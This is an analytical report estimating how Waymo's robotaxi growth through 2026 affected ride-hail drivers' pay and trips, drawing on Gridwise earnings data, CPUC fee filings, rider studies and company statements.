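Hourly pay in San Francisco had fallen 6.9% by July 2025, while national pay had risen 1%, a gap of 7.9 percentage points. Berger and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for taxi drivers across 50 cities, whereas Gridwise had four or five robotaxi cities and one national average. Gridwise says it can't attribute the differences to robotaxis, and it repeats that warning in a later comparison covering two years, *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*.

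Comparing Phoenix pay in 2024 and 2025 misses any harm Waymo had already done by 2024, and it had carried paying passengers there without a driver since 2020. If robotaxis had cut hourly pay by 5% by 2024 and their numbers had then stopped growing, the comparison would show no effect, even though drivers were still earning 5% less than they would have without robotaxis. The 3.8% fall to July 2025 could reflect only what changed in the final year.

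Los Angeles is a better test in this respect because nearly all of Waymo's growth there falls within the second comparison. Waymo opened to the public there in November 2024 with about 100 cars and had more than 600 by October 2025, according to KQED's *Waymo Continues To Increase Its Footprint In Los Angeles* (2025).

Trips per hour in Los Angeles fell about 7 points more than they did nationally, and 600 Waymo cars could account for a good part of that gap. They could account for nearly all of it only on generous assumptions, including that every Waymo passenger would otherwise have ridden with a human driver. The Star puts Waymo at 250,000 rides a week from 1,500 cars, or about 24 rides per car per day. At that rate, 600 cars would provide roughly 100,000 rides a week. Axios gives the average Uber driver $513 a week at about $23 an hour, or some 22 hours of work. If all of the roughly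 100,000 people who drive for Uber in Los Angeles County worked those hours and completed 1.5 trips an hour, they would provide 3.3 million rides a week. Waymo's rides would equal about 3% of that total, or 6% if only half of those drivers worked in a given week.

A survey by the USC Schaeffer Center also suggests that Waymo was still a small competitor in Los Angeles. Only 5% of Angelenos had used a robotaxi in the past year, while about 28% had used an ordinary ride-hail service. The survey also found financial strain among people who work in entertainment, one of the city's main industries, and people short of money take fewer Uber rides whether or not Waymo is available.

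If Waymo was the main cause, San Francisco should show the largest losses, because Waymo had by far its largest share there. San Francisco did in the first comparison, but in the second, pay fell more than twice as much in Los Angeles, so other local conditions must have mattered. Underscore_SF points out that the number of drivers in the Bay Area also rose during and after the pandemic, which could lower hourly pay even without robotaxis.

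San Francisco's gap with the nation also narrowed, from 7.9 points in July to 3.5 in the last quarter, while Waymo was growing quickly. This could be because drivers responded to lower pay by leaving, as the fare study by Hall and colleagues predicts, or because the July fall had little to do with Waymo. Gridwise's averages can't show which explanation is right, because drivers who quit drop out of them. The two periods also overlap, so the 6.9% and the 1.7% can't be added together.

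Gridwise's sample may also be unrepresentative. It has records of more than 800 million trips, but they come from people who chose to use an app that tracks their earnings. Those people probably drive more than most drivers and think harder about when and where to work. Bird says 91% of Lyft's drivers work less than 20 hours a week. If Gridwise's users are mainly full-timers, its averages are useful for describing the drivers with the most to lose, but they aren't averages for all drivers. The January release also has no margins of error, so it's hard to tell a 0.4% fall in Phoenix from no change.

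The figures are decent evidence that drivers in these cities had a worse 2025 than drivers elsewhere, but weaker evidence that Waymo was the cause. They cannot be used to estimate how much of the loss Waymo caused.

### Austin drivers who lost 30% to 40%

Several veteran drivers in Austin told The Rideshare Guy that their earnings had dropped, some by 30% to 40% from a year earlier, which is far worse than a 5.3% fall in hourly pay. Almost all of them dated the decline to Waymo's arrival, though Waymo had only about 100 cars in the city at the time.

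The average loss can be small even when some drivers lose this much. If a tenth of Austin's drivers lost 35% and the rest lost 2%, the average loss would be 5.3%. There is reason to expect uneven losses, since Waymo's cars covered only part of Austin and Uber decided which requests went to them. In the New York simulation that UCLA Anderson Review describes, the platform sent robotaxis to the busiest areas, where they made the most money, and tended to give them priority over human drivers. A driver who had always worked downtown would lose much more than one who worked in the suburbs.

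A hundred cars could also take more work from drivers than one might expect. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said the Waymo cars on its app in Austin and Atlanta completed more trips a day than 99% of its drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. At 24 rides each, 100 cars would provide 2,400 rides a day. A full-time driver who usually completes 12 trips a day and loses 35% of them loses about four. Waymo's cars could therefore have taken about a third of the work of some 600 full-time drivers, if no other driver lost any trips. A few hundred drivers could have lost that much, but such losses couldn't have been common among several thousand.

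The drivers were also talking about income, which depends on hours as well as hourly pay, while Gridwise's figure covered only hourly pay. Someone who cuts a 50-hour week to 35 because the offers are so poor works 30% fewer hours. If hourly pay also falls 5.3%, their income drops by 34%, but Gridwise's figure shows only the 5.3%. Drivers who count only what is left after paying for the car are worse off still.

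None of this shows that Waymo caused the losses. The drivers said they had allowed for seasonal swings, but they could hardly separate Waymo's effect from that of the bonus cuts over the same months. People who have had a bad year are also more likely to want to talk about it. In The Rideshare Guy's YouTube poll, which drew more than 1,000 votes, only a third of respondents said they were worried about robotaxis. The site argues that drivers' perceptions may matter more than the data, which is reasonable for predicting whether they will quit but not for measuring how much they lost.

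### Lyft's $30 an hour

Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, gave a more favorable account of pay that autumn. In The Verge's *Lyft CEO David Risher on paying drivers more*, he said drivers grossed about $30 an hour nationally and kept about $20 after fuel, repairs and other costs. The $30 is for only the time they spend driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger.

Lyft's figure of $30 per busy hour is consistent with the $23 an hour that Gridwise reported in April. Leaving aside that Gridwise's figure covers both platforms, the two agree if drivers are busy for about 77% of their time online. But Lyft's figure leaves out idle time, so it can't show the harm that drivers feared most. If robotaxis took enough passengers to cut busy time to 70%, a driver would make $21 for each hour online, and Lyft could still accurately report $30.

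Risher acknowledged this, saying "I can't guarantee demand". Lyft does guarantee drivers at least 70% of what riders pay over a week, after insurance, and makes up any shortfall. Like Proposition 22's minimum, the guarantee does not help a driver who gets too few rides. Risher added that many drivers fill their waiting time with Uber rides. That works when only one app is short of rides, but Waymo was taking passengers from both.

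### Forecasts at the start of 2026

Gridwise's January release also cited projections by the research firm S&P Global that robotaxis would probably have to charge about $1 a mile to make money at scale. Presumably only fares that low would attract enough riders to keep large fleets busy. Rides with human drivers cost about $3.25 a mile. Waymo's fares were far above $1 a mile in 2025 and typically higher than Uber's.

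S&P Global expected robotaxis to provide about 10% of American ride-hail trips by 2030 and to overtake human drivers around 2041. Green concluded that people would "continue to dominate rideshare for decades to come", though 2041 was only 15 years away. In October 2025, Morningstar analyst Mark Giarelli expected robotaxis to reach about half of American and Canadian ride-hailing within ten years. Risher thought drivers would be needed beyond the working lives of 99% of Lyft's current drivers, but most of the work could disappear long before the last driver goes.

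The 10% projection implies a lot of growth. In April 2025, S&P Global forecast that the whole market would grow from 3.6 billion trips in 2024 to 15 billion in 2040, Axios reported. At a steady rate, that would mean about 6 billion trips in 2030, and a tenth of them would be nearly 12 million a week. Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week in early 2026, so robotaxi rides would have to double every year. That isn't absurd, since Waymo had just quadrupled its rides in a year.

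The size of the market matters more to drivers than the date when robotaxis overtake them. In the April forecast, robotaxis make about half of the 15 billion trips in 2040, which leaves human drivers with about 7.5 billion, twice as many as they had in 2024. If the market stayed at 3.6 billion trips and robotaxis still took half, drivers would lose half their trips and have 1.8 billion left.

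## March 2026: what 500,000 rides a week amounts to

In March 2026, Waymo posted on X that it was giving 500,000 paid rides a week, according to *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh, 2026). A month earlier, Waymo had put the figure at more than 400,000 in *Accelerating our global growth* (2026), which announced a $16 billion investment round. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, confirmed the new number in April on the *Q1 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026).

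Neither Waymo nor Pichai gave ride counts by city or figures for ride length and price. The ten cities were Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta, Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. Waymo had only just opened in the last four and was letting in only selected users there, according to TechCentral.ie's *Waymo robot taxis now running in 10 US cities* (2026). Those four probably added few rides, so an average of 50,000 per city would be misleading.

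Most of the rides were in California. Waymo gave a million paid rides there in September 2025, Donnelly notes, or about 233,000 a week. Its total for all cities was 250,000 a week in April 2025 and more than 400,000 in February 2026. If it grew steadily, the total was around 325,000 in September, and California accounted for about 70% of it. The same share of 500,000 would be 350,000 rides a week. That is a guess, since Waymo was also growing elsewhere, but it's better than assuming an even split.

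### How fast the rides grew

Waymo was giving about 10,000 rides a week in early 2023 and passed 200,000 two years later, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Human Progress' *Waymo has doubled its weekly robotaxi rides in less than a year*. Growth from May 2024 looks like this:

| Month | Paid rides a week | Weekly rides added per month since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | |
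| August 2024 | 100,000 | 17,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 19,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 23,000 |

Weekly rides took three months to double the first time and eleven months the last time. Growth was nearly linear, with Waymo adding roughly 20,000 weekly rides every month. Its 15 million rides in 2025, an average of 288,000 a week, are consistent with the table.

Waymo's co-chief executive told Bloomberg that the company was aiming for a million rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Levin's *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. To get there from 500,000 in nine months, Waymo would have to add about 56,000 weekly rides each month, more than twice its recent pace.

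### Rides per car

Waymo had 3,067 cars in December 2025. At 500,000 rides a week, that fleet would have averaged about 23 rides per car per day. The March average was probably lower, because the fleet had almost certainly grown by then. A safety recall that spring covered 3,800 vehicles, according to Rallies' *Alphabet’s First-Quarter $5.7 B AI Revenues Strain Budgets* (2026). If Waymo had about 3,500 cars in March, each averaged about 20 rides a day.

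In 2025, when Waymo had 1,500 cars and 250,000 weekly rides, each car gave about 24 rides a day. So Waymo doubled its rides by doubling its fleet, and each car was no busier than before. At 20 to 23 rides a day per car, a million rides a week would take about 6,100 to 7,100 cars. Drivers can therefore use the number of cars Waymo sends to their city as an early sign of how much competition to expect.

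An average human driver would need about 15 hours to match a car that gives 23 rides in a day. The car reaches that number because it can work through the morning rush, the evening rush and bar closing time, not because it is faster than a person.

### From rides to hours and jobs

Gridwise's national averages imply that human drivers complete 1.55 trips per working hour. At that rate, 500,000 rides a week would take about 323,000 hours, the work of about 8,100 drivers working 40 hours each. At Gridwise's average of $15.78 a ride, the platforms would have paid those drivers $7.9 million a week, or about $410 million a year, before the drivers' expenses.

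These totals assume that every Waymo passenger would otherwise have taken an Uber or Lyft with a human driver. Some would have walked, taken a bus, driven themselves or stayed at home. The share who would have gone with a human ride-hail driver is called the substitution rate, and the results scale with it:

| Substitution rate | Human rides replaced per week | Driver hours | Drivers at 40 hours | Drivers at 20 hours | Gross pay per week |
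|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 125,000 | 81,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | $2.0 million |
| 50% | 250,000 | 162,000 | 4,000 | 8,100 | $3.9 million |
| 100% | 500,000 | 323,000 | 8,100 | 16,200 | $7.9 million |

Few drivers work even 20 hours a week, let alone 40. BRG's *Economic Impact Analysis* (2025), published by the industry's campaign group, covers about 1.6 million people who gave at least one ride or made at least one delivery in California in a year. Nearly 70% of them worked fewer than five hours a week, and only 7% worked 20 or more. These figures include people who only deliver food, so they don't describe ride-hail drivers alone, but they are consistent with Lyft's statement that 91% of its drivers work less than 20 hours.

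The campaign has an interest in showing that most drivers are casual, because that supports treating them as contractors. Counting drivers rather than hours also understates how much of the work the busier ones do. If the drivers in BRG's four groups average 2.5, 7.5, 15 and 30 hours a week, the busiest 7% would supply about a third of all the hours. A robotaxi that takes a ride at random is therefore far more likely to take it from a particular full-time driver than from a particular driver who works only on Friday nights.

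The table expresses the lost work under each assumption as a number of jobs, but it doesn't show how many people stopped driving or which drivers bear the loss. At a 50% substitution rate, 8,100 people who drive 20 hours a week could lose all their hours, or 81,000 such people could lose a tenth of theirs. Drivers might also keep the same hours and earn less per hour.

### Why $7.9 million is too high

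Gridwise's $15.78 is an average over all trips, including long ones to the airport and the suburbs, while Waymo's rides are mostly short. Waymo's passengers in California travelled nearly five million miles in September 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*. Over a million rides, that averages just under five miles each.

Even five miles overstates the length of a ride, because the mileage counts each passenger separately, according to Voronoi's notes to the same data. A couple who ride four miles together add eight to the total. With an average of 1.3 passengers, the typical ride would be less than four miles. Waymo still drove mostly on city streets that September, and rides may have become longer once it used freeways more.

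There is no published figure for what human drivers would have earned on those rides, but Gridwise's prices allow a rough correction. Uber's median price is about 73% of its average price, and Lyft's is about 76%. If drivers' pay on an ordinary city ride is below average by a similar proportion, it is about $11.75. All 500,000 rides would then be worth $5.9 million a week in driver pay, and half of them $2.9 million.

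The estimate of hours is also too high, because a driver who does only short trips in a dense city can fit more of them into an hour. At two trips an hour instead of 1.55, the 500,000 rides would take 250,000 hours, or about 6,250 full-time jobs. Waymo's focus on the rush hours, when drivers wait least, lowers the estimate further.

Drivers who lose a ride also save on fuel and wear, so their loss after expenses is even smaller. But they still owe their car payment and insurance, no matter how many rides they give.

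### Set against Uber, the country and California

At the March rate, Waymo would give 26 million rides in a year, about 0.2% of the roughly 13.5 billion trips Uber's app handled worldwide in 2025. This comparison is a poor guide to Waymo's competition with drivers, because Uber's total includes food deliveries and trips in dozens of countries where Waymo has no cars. It also includes the Waymo rides that passengers in Austin and Atlanta booked through Uber.

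S&P Global's estimate of 3.6 billion American ride-hail trips in 2024 is a fairer comparison. At 500,000 rides a week, Waymo would provide 26 million a year, about 0.7% of that total. JPMorgan's analysts expect Waymo to have 7% of the American market by 2030, according to Oh. If the market stayed at 3.6 billion trips, that share would be nearly five million rides a week, about ten times the March figure.

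Donnelly puts Uber and Lyft trips in California at 300 to 320 million a year and attributes the figure to the CPUC. An official total is hard to find. Commission staff told legislators at a June 2025 hearing that the CPUC collects data on every trip (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Communications and Conveyance*, 2025). But the companies can mark the data they submit as confidential, and the commission then withholds it until somebody challenges the claim.

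In August 2025 the CPUC ruled that most of the trip data for 2021 to 2024 must be made public, as Kjos describes in *The CPUC Adopts Final Decision Mandating Transparency for Transportation Companies*. Lyft objected, and the commission's *Order Granting Limited Rehearing of Decision 25-08-035* reopened part of the case.

A small fee offers a way around this. California charges Uber, Lyft and similar companies 10 cents for every completed trip to pay for rides in wheelchair-accessible vehicles, as explained by Jew, Thoron and Huneycutt (2025), in *2024 Annual Benchmark Report*. In the CalMatters transcript, the commission's staff listed driverless services separately from such companies, so the fee presumably doesn't cover Waymo's rides. If it doesn't, ten times the fee money in dollars is the number of human-driven trips. The commission doesn't publish the fee money in one place, but three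 of its documents together nearly cover it:

- The companies kept about $14.4 million in the year to June 2024, because they had spent at least that much on accessible rides themselves.
- Local agencies in 15 counties received the leftover fees there, $10.7 million according to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19154* (2025). Sacramento's $3.2 million seems to include several years of fees, and counting only one year for it brings the total down to about $8.4 million.
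- The other 43 counties had $14.4 million left over from two years, or $7.2 million a year, according to the CPUC's *Access for All Program Notice of Funding Availability* (2026).

These add up to $30 million, which corresponds to 300 million trips. The periods don't match exactly, so the result could easily be off by 10%, but it supports Donnelly's range.

Uber and Lyft therefore give about six million rides a week in California. If Waymo was giving 350,000 there in March 2026, its volume was about 6% of theirs. That is about eight times the national percentage, but it is still a statewide figure that combines San Francisco with places like Fresno, where Waymo didn't operate.

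### San Francisco and Los Angeles

The same fee can be used to count rides in a single city. A company can claim back no more than it collected in a given county and quarter, so one that spends more than that on accessible rides will claim exactly what it collected. Uber claimed $638,553.90 for San Francisco for the second quarter of 2026 in its *Advice Letter No. 42A Supplement* (2026). Uber says it spent more than $3 million on accessible vehicles that quarter, so it probably reached the limit. If so, it provided 6.39 million rides that began in the city, or about 490,000 a week.

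By the same reasoning, Lyft, which reported $285,597.50 for San Francisco in the last quarter of 2025, gave about 217,000 rides a week there. The expenses that Uber and Lyft list for each county in these two filings are all exact multiples of 10 cents. This supports the method, because a sum of 10-cent fees has to be a multiple of 10 cents, while an ordinary expense total would be one only about a tenth of the time.

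Uber and Lyft together were giving roughly 710,000 rides a week that started in San Francisco. That figure excludes rides from the airport, which is in San Mateo County.

Waymo's own number for the city has to be estimated. If California had 350,000 of its rides and Los Angeles perhaps 125,000, the Bay Area had 225,000, and some of those began outside San Francisco. A range of 125,000 to 200,000 for the city seems reasonable. The comparisons then look like this:

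| | Human-driven rides per week | Waymo rides per week | Waymo's rides as a percentage of the human-driven ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber worldwide, with deliveries | 260 million | 500,000 | 0.2% |
| United States | 69 million | 500,000 | 0.7% |
| California | 6 million | 350,000 (estimate) | 6% |
| Los Angeles County | 2.3 million (estimate) | 125,000 (estimate) | 5% |
| San Francisco | 710,000 | 125,000 to 200,000 (estimate) | 18% to 28% |

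The Los Angeles row is based on Lyft's filing, which implies about 700,000 Lyft rides a week there, and on the assumption that Uber is as far ahead of Lyft as it is in San Francisco. The result suggests that the earlier figure of 3.3 million Uber rides a week, implied by the number of people who drive for Uber in the county, was too high. Even with the lower estimate, 125,000 Waymo rides would be about 5% of the human total in Los Angeles and 18% in San Francisco, because Los Angeles is a much bigger market.

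Someone who drives 20 hours a week would normally give about 31 rides. If every Waymo ride replaced a human one and all drivers across the country shared the loss equally, that driver would lose one ride about every five weeks, too few to notice. Under the same assumptions, a San Francisco driver working those hours would lose five to seven rides a week. At a 50% substitution rate, the San Francisco loss would be about half that, still a few hours' work a month.

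These are losses compared with a San Francisco that had no Waymo, and they can occur while the number of human-driven rides is rising. Uber's rides there apparently did rise. The CPUC's *Advice Letter Status Certificate* (2026) approves $573,100.90 for the third quarter of 2025, or about 5.7 million rides, and the figure for the second quarter of 2026 was 11% higher. Part of the increase could be seasonal, since the third quarter is in summer and the second is in spring. Still, the increase rules out the possibility that each new Waymo ride in the city meant one fewer for Uber and nothing else changed.

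## April to December 2026: Waymo's growth, its prices and where its riders came from

Waymo's growth in California stalled soon after it announced 500,000 rides a week. Its weekly rides in the state peaked at 330,400 in April, fell through the summer and reached a new high only in September. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, works through the CPUC's ride counts up to that month:

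| 2026 | Waymo rides a week in California |
|---|---|
| April | 330,400 |
| May | about 325,000 |
| June | 315,000 |
| July and August | 288,000 |
| September | 357,000 |

The May figure is a calculation, the second quarter's rides minus those of April and June.

Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, but most of that growth came by April. Its weekly rides in the state grew by about 13,000 a month between September 2025 and April 2026, then by about 5,000 a month through September.

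The April peak also means that California had at most about 330,000, or two-thirds, of the 500,000 weekly rides Waymo announced in March, so the earlier estimate of 350,000 was slightly too high.

The pause in freeway rides probably explains part of the summer dip. Waymo opened these rides to the public in November 2025, stopped them in May after its cars drove into construction zones, and began gradually bringing them back at the end of July. The timing doesn't fit perfectly, because total rides fell only a little in the first six weeks of the pause. The summer of 2025 was also weak. Hubbard attributes that to protests in Los Angeles, but two weak summers in a row may just reflect a regular seasonal slowdown.

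Waymo has since lost access to freeways again. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and a day later another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, and that Waymo also paused freeway rides in every other city. If rides in California fell by about 13%, as they did between April and the summer, they would drop to roughly 310,000 a week. Human drivers would presumably get back some of the longer trips while the ban lasts.

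### Nearly half the miles carry nobody

Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, 18% more than in the second, while giving 3% fewer rides. The share of those miles with no passenger in the car rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. The cars drove about 8.2 miles per ride, 4.25 with a passenger and 3.9 without. In the second quarter they drove about 6.7 miles per ride, 2.8 of them without a passenger.

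Some empty driving is unavoidable because a car has to get to its next pickup. But the miles cars drove with no ride assigned rose 50% in one quarter, so longer drives to pickups can't be the main reason empty driving increased.

Hubbard suggests that the fleet grew faster than demand, that Waymo was moving cars to prepare for new territory, or that it spread them less efficiently while only part of the freeway network was open. Waymo did have new territory to prepare for, since in August the CPUC let it expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Waymo's filing for the quarter lists 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 tracts in five.

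Monthly mileage data would help distinguish these explanations. If the empty share fell in September, when rides jumped by 24%, the cause was probably weak demand in July and August. If it stayed high, Waymo either was preparing to expand or had bought more cars than it could fill.

### Fourteen cities and the million-ride target

Waymo was in 11 cities by April, according to *Uber Eyes $10B Robotaxi Investment* (Zuowski, 2026). In September it began accepting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, its 12th to 14th cities according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

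The new cities add little to the national total so far. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's breakdown of the fleet, with more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens each in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. The whole fleet had at least 3,800 cars and covered about 1,600 square miles. In late October Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

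Waymo's latest national count, from November, is "more than half a million" trips a week on surface streets. That is about the same round number as in March, but trips could have grown a fair amount in between. California's cars averaged about 24 rides a day in September. The national total was about 630,000 rides a week if the 1,650 or so cars elsewhere were as busy, and just under 500,000 if they were half as busy.

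Either way, Waymo is far from the million weekly rides it projected for the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, it would have to add at least 370,000 weekly rides, more than it gives in all of California. Investors had taken Waymo's growth seriously. Uber's shares fell nearly 6% on the day in December 2025 when Waymo published its ride numbers and the projection, according to Asianet Newsable's *Is Uber stock a good buy after slipping 10% in a month* (2025).

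### Why Waymo's share in San Francisco seems to have fallen

YipitData estimates that in June 2026 Waymo had 15% of gross bookings in each of San Francisco and Los Angeles, and 16% in Phoenix. Business Insider published the estimates, and Sahara (2026) summarises them in Russian in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*. Waymo's share had recently been as high as 16% in San Francisco, 17% in Los Angeles and 19% in Phoenix.

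YipitData's April 2025 estimate of Waymo's share in San Francisco, 27%, covered only the area Waymo served at the time, and Sahara notes that this area changed as Waymo expanded. The apparent drop of nearly half over the next 14 months is therefore almost certainly not a real loss of share.

Suppose riders spend $100 in the centre of a city and Waymo gets $27 of it. Waymo then expands into suburbs where riders spend another $150, and gets 5% of that, or $7.50. Its bookings have grown by 28%, to $34.50, but its share of spending has fallen by about half, from 27% to 13.8%, even though human drivers have won back no business. The June figures also come from the middle of the freeway pause, when Waymo's rides in California were already falling.

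The size of the area matters just as much when comparing cities. Waymo's estimated 125,000 weekly rides in Los Angeles would account for only about 6% of the county's ride-hail spending, even if its fares were 20% higher than its rivals'. To get 15%, YipitData must have either counted an area with little more than a third of the county's human-driven rides or had too many Waymo riders in its panel. The first seems more likely, since Waymo's cars covered only a little over 120 square miles in Los Angeles.

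Few people in the county use robotaxis. USC Schaeffer's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) reports that 5% of the 1,280 residents surveyed between February and May, or about 64 people, had taken one in the past year, with a margin of error of a little over one percentage point. The 5% includes people who tried Waymo once and leaves out tourists, who take some of the rides.

Like Uber and Lyft's customers, the 5% are younger and more likely to have a degree than other residents, which is a reason to expect Waymo to take rides from human drivers. But some of Waymo's rides could be new. In the same survey, 21% of women thought driverless cars were safe from harassment or crime, while only 13% thought so of cars with a driver. Men saw little difference. A woman who would never take an Uber alone at night may take a Waymo, which would be a new ride, though human drivers would still lose the rides of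 women who switch from Uber.

### What 268 Waymo riders did next

The most direct evidence on whether Waymo's rides are new comes from YipitData, which followed established Uber riders in Los Angeles, the Bay Area and Phoenix. It identified 268 who first used Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025 and compared their rides in the first half of 2025 with those in the first half of 2026. The comparison group was 9,493 Uber riders in the same places who never used Waymo.

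Uber trips fell 13.8% among people who started using Waymo and 13.2% among those who didn't. The new Waymo users' total rides across Uber, Lyft and Waymo rose 11%, from 22.8 to 25.3 in six months, while the other group's total fell from 12.9 to 11.4.

Uber trips fell by 13% in both groups even though Uber was growing in these cities, probably because YipitData followed people who were already regular riders in early 2025. Some of them moved away, bought a car or lost interest, and the study leaves out the new riders who replaced them at Uber. The study therefore needs a comparison group, and the fall among adopters isn't by itself evidence that Waymo reduced their Uber use.

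There are three problems with taking the results at face value and concluding that Waymo took almost no business from Uber. The least obvious is that Waymo may have taken rides from Lyft, even if it took none from Uber. Adopters took 18.6 Uber trips in the first half of 2025, which leaves 4.2 rides with Lyft. A year later they took about 16 Uber trips, which leaves 9.3 rides for Lyft and Waymo together. YipitData doesn't show how those 9.3 rides were split.

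The second problem is that people chose whether to try Waymo. The comparison works only if, without Waymo, adopters would have cut back on rides as much as everyone else did, and they might not have. Someone who has just sold a car or started going out more is likely to take more rides and also more likely to install another app. Before they used Waymo, the adopters already took 72% more Uber trips than the other group.

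Both problems affect the substitution rate. Here is the rate that YipitData's averages imply under different assumptions:

| What adopters would have done without Waymo | If they still take 4 Lyft rides | If they take only 2 Lyft rides |
|---|---|---|
| Cut back as much as non-adopters | 2% | 29% |
| Kept riding as much as before | 53% | 66% |

The 29% figure assumes that adopters took 2 rides with Lyft in early 2026, in addition to the 16 they took with Uber. If they had cut back like everyone else, they would have taken 20.1 rides, all with human drivers, so drivers lost 2.1 rides. That is 29% of the 7.3 rides adopters took with Waymo.

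The third problem is the small sample. YipitData gives no margins of error, but a rough one can be estimated. If the year-to-year change in a person's Uber trips typically varies by about 15 trips, the average change for 268 people is uncertain by 1.8 trips either way, or about 10% of what they took before. So even though the declines of 13.8% and 13.2% are nearly identical, Uber could have lost more than one trip per adopter, out of the perhaps five to seven that each took with Waymo.

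YipitData acknowledges most of this, calling the results associations and saying they may not extend to later or more typical riders. It sells data to investors on all sides, so it has no obvious stake in the answer.

### What their credit cards show

Earnest Analytics was more pessimistic about Uber, concluding from card spending that Waymo is taking money from it. The average Uber user in Earnest's data spent $189 on Uber in the quarter before first paying for a Waymo and $174 in the fourth quarter after, a fall that Earnest puts at 7.5%.

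It describes no comparison group, which is a serious weakness. YipitData's non-adopters, who never rode in a Waymo, still cut their Uber trips by 13% in a year. The two studies cover different years, and one measures trips while the other measures dollars, but regular riders evidently start to use Uber less for all sorts of reasons. Also, if people tend to try Waymo when they need a lot of rides, their Uber spending will be unusually high just before and will probably fall afterwards anyway.

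The riders in Earnest's data were also very early Waymo users. The data end in January 2025, so anyone with four quarters of spending after a first Waymo ride must have taken that ride by about the start of 2024. A few months earlier, Waymo had only around 1% of San Francisco's ride-hail spending.

Those riders' Uber spending had risen 7.2% in the year before they first used Waymo. Higher fares may explain some of that, but it suggests that people who take up Waymo had already been increasing their use of ride-hail. If so, YipitData's adopters probably wouldn't have cut back like everyone else without Waymo, and the lower row of the table is closer to the truth than the upper one.

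Earnest Analytics also found that 33% of Waymo's customers returned 13 quarters after their first ride, compared with 23% for Uber and 14% for Lyft. This is evidence against Lyft's suggestion in 2025 that many people were riding for the novelty, though customers who signed up in 2021 were presumably enthusiasts. App data for the first half of 2026 are more mixed. Apptopia's *Waymo’s robotaxi lead is shrinking* reports that use fell among Waymo's core riders, aged 26 to 45, and rose among younger riders, though roughly 60% of the younger riders were still dropping out by June.

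A substitution rate of about a half seems a sensible guess from this evidence, though anything from a quarter to three-quarters is hard to rule out. Both studies began with people who already used Uber, so they leave out Waymo riders who came from buses or their own cars. Including those riders would lower the rate.

### Uber's argument that robotaxis enlarge the market

Uber told its investors early in 2026 that robotaxis "will expand — not shrink — our total addressable market", according to company documents quoted in Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Means Way Mo’ Cars, According To Uber Docs* (2026). Lyft had argued much the same in 2025, reasoning that extra cars attract extra rides. As evidence, Uber said that Austin and Atlanta, where its app offers Waymo's cars, were among its fastest-growing American markets, and that human-driven trips there were growing too. It also said that robotaxis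 had enlarged the whole market in San Francisco. On Uber's February call with analysts, its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, added that Uber's own bookings there had accelerated.

The mechanism makes sense in Austin and Atlanta, where someone who requests an Uber can get a Waymo, but less sense in San Francisco, where Waymo takes bookings only through its own app. There, Waymo can shorten an Uber customer's wait only by drawing other riders away from Uber and leaving more drivers free, which would help the customer but hurt the drivers.

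Uber later gave a different explanation for its growth in California. On Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, its finance chief said that trips had grown much faster in Los Angeles and San Francisco than in the rest of the country. He credited insurance savings, which Uber was reinvesting in the market, especially in California. The World Cup also helped that quarter. If cheaper insurance caused the growth, Waymo didn't cause it, and Uber might have grown even faster without Waymo.

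Uber itself has warned against reading too much into San Francisco, where regulation and demographics are unusual, according to PYMNTS's *With 200 Million Monthly Users, Uber Readies for Autonomous Rides*. It also has an interest in calming shareholders who worry about Waymo. The argument may still be right, but it includes no ride counts for the cities in question and no estimate of what would have happened without robotaxis.

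Khosrowshahi went further in May and said that Waymo's launches were not affecting Uber's business (Jain, 2026, *Uber CEO Says Waymo Rollout ‘Not Impacting’ Business*). That is very likely true for the company as a whole. Uber's app handles about 300 million trips a week worldwide, and only about 490,000 of them start in San Francisco. Losing a quarter of its rides in the city would reduce its total by 0.04%.

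Waymo says much the same as Uber. Its regional policy manager, Anthony Perez, told a panel in New York that after five years of Waymo in Phoenix "the drivers didn't disappear", and that the company wanted to replace private cars. Drivers could have stayed in Phoenix but earned much less. Streetsblog USA notes that Uber and Lyft once promised New York that they would replace private cars, and that car ownership there did not fall.

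A bigger market would help drivers only if they got enough of the new rides. Uber reports rapid growth in Los Angeles, but *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) cites Gridwise data showing that drivers there have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived.

### Prices and waiting times

If Waymo were cheaper or faster than Uber, it would be easy to see why riders switched. It was neither. The newest comparison comes from Obi, a company whose app compares ride-hail prices, and covers the Bay Area up to early 2026. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* gives the averages, from which one can work back to the prices in April 2025:

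| | Price, April 2025 | Price, early 2026 | Change | Wait for pickup, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 | −3.6% | 5.7 minutes |
| Uber | $15.60 | $17.47 | +12% | 3.2 minutes |
| Lyft | $14.46 | $15.47 | +7% | 5.1 minutes |

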